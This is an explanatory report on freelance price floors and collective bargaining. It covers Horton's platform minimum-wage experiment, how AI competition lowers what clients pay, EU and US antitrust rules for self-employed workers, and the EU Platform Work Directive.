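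Undercutting has limits even without an agreement among freelancers. Clients in these records who hired someone chose a bid from the cheapest tenth only slightly more than a tenth of the time. They considered just 18 applicants on average, usually the earliest, and saw real differences between them. Stanton and Thomas estimate that freelancers' bids were 28% above their costs on average, and a 2023 survey of 113 workers gave similar figures. These limits could weaken if clients start using AI to read and compare every application.

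### A minimum wage on a freelance platform

A platform's software can refuse low bids, even if its freelancers don't trust one another. Horton (2017), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, tested this on 159,656 hourly job openings at a large online platform. Three quarters of the openings had no minimum, and the rest were randomly assigned a floor of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Applicants who bid less saw a message that their bid was too low and had to raise it before they could apply. Neither clients nor applicants knew about the experiment.

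The floors had the largest effect on administrative support and similar low-paid work, where median pay was about $4 an hour. The table shows approximate changes for that group, compared with jobs that had no floor.

| Floor | Hourly pay of people hired | Hours worked per filled job |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | +15% | −15% |
| $3 | +25% | −20% |
| $4 | +40% | −20% |

Clients hired nearly as often, but for far fewer hours. Across all kinds of work, the share of openings that led to a hire fell from 35% to about 33% with the $4 floor, and by less with the lower floors. Total hours across all openings, counting unfilled jobs as zero, fell by between 13% and 19%, according to the appendix of the 2025 version of Horton's paper. Higher pay rates and fewer hours roughly cancelled out, and Horton found no detectable increase in earnings.

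Hours fell partly because clients hired more productive workers. Suppose one applicant asks $2 an hour and would take ten hours to clean up a spreadsheet, while another asks $4 and would take six. The client hires the first and pays $20. With a $3 floor, the first applicant would cost $30, so the client hires the second for $24. Hourly pay doubles, hours fall by 40%, and the first applicant loses the job. In low-paid work with a $4 floor, the people hired had earned about 15% more per hour in their earlier jobs than those hired without a floor. Horton estimates that this switch explains about half of the fall in hours.

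After the experiment, the platform set a $3 minimum for all hourly jobs. Horton compared the following weeks with the same period a year earlier. Hourly pay rose by 10% to 15%, hours fell by about 6%, and clients again shifted towards hiring more productive workers. Workers who used to ask for between $2 and $3 an hour had to raise their bids, and their chance of winning any one job fell by more than half. They did not apply for more jobs or leave the platform in greater numbers, but Horton followed them for only two weeks.

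Once the platform-wide minimum took effect, clients posted far fewer of the jobs it was likely to affect, Horton reports in the published version. The experiment could not measure this drop because clients had posted their jobs before the software assigned a minimum.

### What changes when clients can use AI?

Clients in Horton's experiment had few alternatives. The other major platforms also had minimum wages, though at different levels, and he found no sign that clients moved their jobs to a rival platform or switched to fixed-price contracts to avoid the minimum. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT, so clients could not give the work to a chatbot.

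A client with AI has a limit on what she will pay a freelancer. The owner of the kitchen shop expected to come out $336 ahead with an AI-written buying guide, while a professional's guide was worth $500 to her before the fee. She would therefore hire the writer only for less than $164. A $150 minimum would stop a rival from undercutting the writer at $90, but with a $180 minimum the owner would use AI instead. The most a client will pay falls as AI improves. Even without a price floor, the firms in *Payrolls to Prompts* were spending a smaller share of their budgets on freelance platforms and a larger share on AI.

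An hourly minimum also does little to stop the price of a finished job from falling. If the minimum is $20 an hour and a set of product descriptions takes five hours, the writer must charge at least $100. If AI cuts the job to two hours, she can charge $40 and still obey the rule. A minimum price per job would prevent this, but someone would have to define a standard job, which is hard when a logo can take an hour or a month.

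### Who would lose from a price floor?

The main argument against price floors is that they hurt the people who can compete only on price. Tala, the virtual assistant in the Philippines who cut her rate to $3.50 to find work, could not have charged that little under a $4 minimum. In Horton's experiment, Bangladeshi workers' share of hires in low-paid jobs fell from about 21% to 18% with the $4 floor, while Americans' share rose from 7% to 10%. The lower floors did not significantly change either group's share, and no floor significantly changed the shares of Indian or Filipino workers.

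The evidence on beginners is less clear. People who had been charging very little lost work, and many beginners charge very little. A beginner who can't offer a discount may also never get her first rating. But the floors had no clear effect on whether clients hired someone new to the platform. Only about 8% of the people hired were new even without a floor, so that share had little room to fall.

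Stanton and Thomas make a broader case against employment rules that raise clients' costs. They modelled a 10% tax on hiring through the platform, similar to the payroll taxes that American employers pay. Clients would post fewer jobs and hire for a smaller share of them, and freelancers' pay would not rise. Even if the platform gave freelancers all the tax money, they would lose overall because the market would shrink. However, the model is based on a time when these platforms were new. A tax also differs from a price floor because it raises the cost of every hire, including an expert at $100 an hour, while a $3 minimum affects only the cheapest work.

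In *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation*, Zipperer disputes the general claim that minimum wages destroy jobs. He argues that they can raise pay without harmful side effects because workers quit less often, firms raise their prices, and low-paid workers move to firms that pay better. This argument is weaker for freelancers because the median contract on Horton's platform lasted about a week, so clients had little to gain from lower turnover.

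Horton's results offer a better defence of a price floor. If total earnings stayed about the same while hours fell, freelancers as a group earned about the same money in less time. But those who lost out often didn't share in the gains, and a Bangladeshi data-entry worker doesn't benefit when a faster rival has more free time. AI might reduce this harm by helping slower workers finish sooner, since clients care about the cost of the whole job. Nobody has tested a price floor in a market where both sides have AI.

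A low minimum rate is therefore easier to defend than a high one. It can rule out the lowest offers without preventing many hires, but it wouldn't help a translator whose rate has dropped from $40 an hour to $25.

### When is it illegal to agree on a price?

Employees can bargain together over wages, but the law generally treats a self-employed person as a business. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits businesses from fixing prices together. If 50 freelance illustrators agree never to charge less than €300, they may be breaking this rule.

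The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) make room for some bargaining. They apply to people who work alone and sell mainly their own labour. Such people can negotiate collectively without breaching Article 101 if they:

- earn at least half of their work income from one client, averaged over one or two years
- do the same or similar work alongside the client's employees
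- work through a digital labour platform and are negotiating with that platform

The Commission also promises not to act against other collective agreements where the client is much stronger than the freelancers. It presumes this imbalance if the client has at least ten staff or a turnover or balance sheet above €2 million, or if the clients negotiating the agreement represent a whole industry.

A translator who earns €18,000 of her €30,000 income from one agency relies on it for 60% of her income, so she and others in her position can bargain with the agency over rates. A colleague who earns equal amounts from six clients doesn't depend on any one of them, but she can still join talks with an agency that employs 40 people. If all her clients are small cafés, the guidelines probably don't help her.

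The guidelines also don't cover the simplest kind of price agreement. Designers who privately agree on a minimum price for logos get no protection, because freelancers must be negotiating with clients or preparing to. Wedding photographers can't use the guidelines to fix what couples pay, because prices charged to consumers are excluded. An agreement outside the guidelines isn't automatically illegal, but its members take the risk that it is.

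Under the Commission's guidelines, a website counts as a digital labour platform if it plays a significant role in matching clients with workers, but not if it only displays advertisements. Handling payments is another sign that it counts. Upwork and Fiverr would probably qualify, so their freelancers could try to negotiate a minimum rate with the company, but the guidelines don't oblige a platform or client to negotiate. The Commission plans to review them by 2030, according to its press release, *Antitrust* (2022).

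### The American rules are less settled

American antitrust law has an exemption for labour disputes, which Congress created in 1914 and widened in 1932 after courts had repeatedly used the law against unions. Courts disagree about whether the exemption covers independent contractors. A federal appeals court applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico in *Confederación Hípica*, but that was still a minority view in 2024, according to JD Supra's *FTC Commissioner Endorses Exempting Organizing Gig Workers From Antitrust Liability*.

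In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, sided with contractors. Its *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity* explains that the antitrust exemption doesn't depend on whether a firm classifies someone as an employee. Contractors who organise or bargain over pay for their labour may be protected too.

The FTC's statement gives freelancers limited security because it doesn't bind courts, other agencies or a client who sues. Federal labour law has excluded independent contractors since 1947, so a client can refuse to negotiate even if the bargaining is legal. The statement is about organising and collective bargaining, so freelancers who only publish a binding price list would have a weaker defence. In 1997 the FTC ruled against an international association of conference interpreters for fixing its members'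 fees.

The statement came days before a change of administration, and critics attacked it at once. *Parting Shots*, an article for the Federalist Society, argued that it contradicted about a century of case law, and Truth on the Market's *Last-Minute Biden Labor-Antitrust Initiatives May 'Have No Future'* suggested it might not last. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission adopted policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption* still lists the statement as adopted and records no later change, which is weak evidence that it remains in force.

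### Rate guides, AI clauses and payment laws

Many professional associations publish rate guides instead of setting prices. ProCopywriters' survey shows members what others charge, and the French Society of Translators suggests how rates for post-editing should compare with rates for translation. Reporting past prices is generally safer under competition law than recommending a minimum. Guides help people who don't know what to charge, but they don't stop someone who needs the work from charging less. Vi, the Vietnamese translator, asked for less than the going rate despite knowing what it was.

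Collective agreements are stronger because they bind clients as well. The European Commission cites two that include self-employed people, a Dutch agreement for drama and dance and a Slovenian one for journalists. German and Spanish law give some economically dependent freelancers the right to bargain.

The best-known agreement with AI clauses is the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios. It sets minimum pay, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, and makes them disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. Screenwriters move from project to project much as freelancers do, but they have two advantages that logo designers lack. American law generally treats screenwriters as employees, and a small group of studios buys most of their work.

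Payment laws help freelancers collect agreed fees, but they don't stop clients from offering less for the next job. New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, in force since 2017, requires a written contract for work worth $800 or more. Clients must pay by the agreed date, or within 30 days of completion if the contract doesn't give one. New York State, Illinois and California have since passed similar laws. These laws can save freelancers unpaid hours chasing invoices and stop clients from cutting an agreed fee after delivery.

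### What the EU's platform law does for freelancers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, mainly targets platforms that control their workers while calling them self-employed. *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A delivery rider whose app sets his pay and assigns his trips could benefit a great deal, because employees can claim the minimum wage and bargain collectively.

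A translator who sets her own rate, chooses her clients and turns down jobs will probably remain self-employed under the EU directive on gig work. The directive doesn't give her a minimum price or stop a rival from charging half as much. It may still help her if software suspends her account, because its main protections against automated decisions cover self-employed platform workers as well as employees. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to get information about automated systems, have a person review significant decisions and contest those decisions.

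Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the countries that still had no law at the start of December were debating one (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

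These national laws will partly determine how many freelancers the directive covers. Poland's draft could cover 400,000 freelancers, and businesses there complain of extra costs and unclear rules, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Dyrektywa o pracy platformowej a freelancerzy* (2026). The directive applies only to work done inside the EU, so a client in Warsaw can still buy a $1 logo from a designer in Dhaka.
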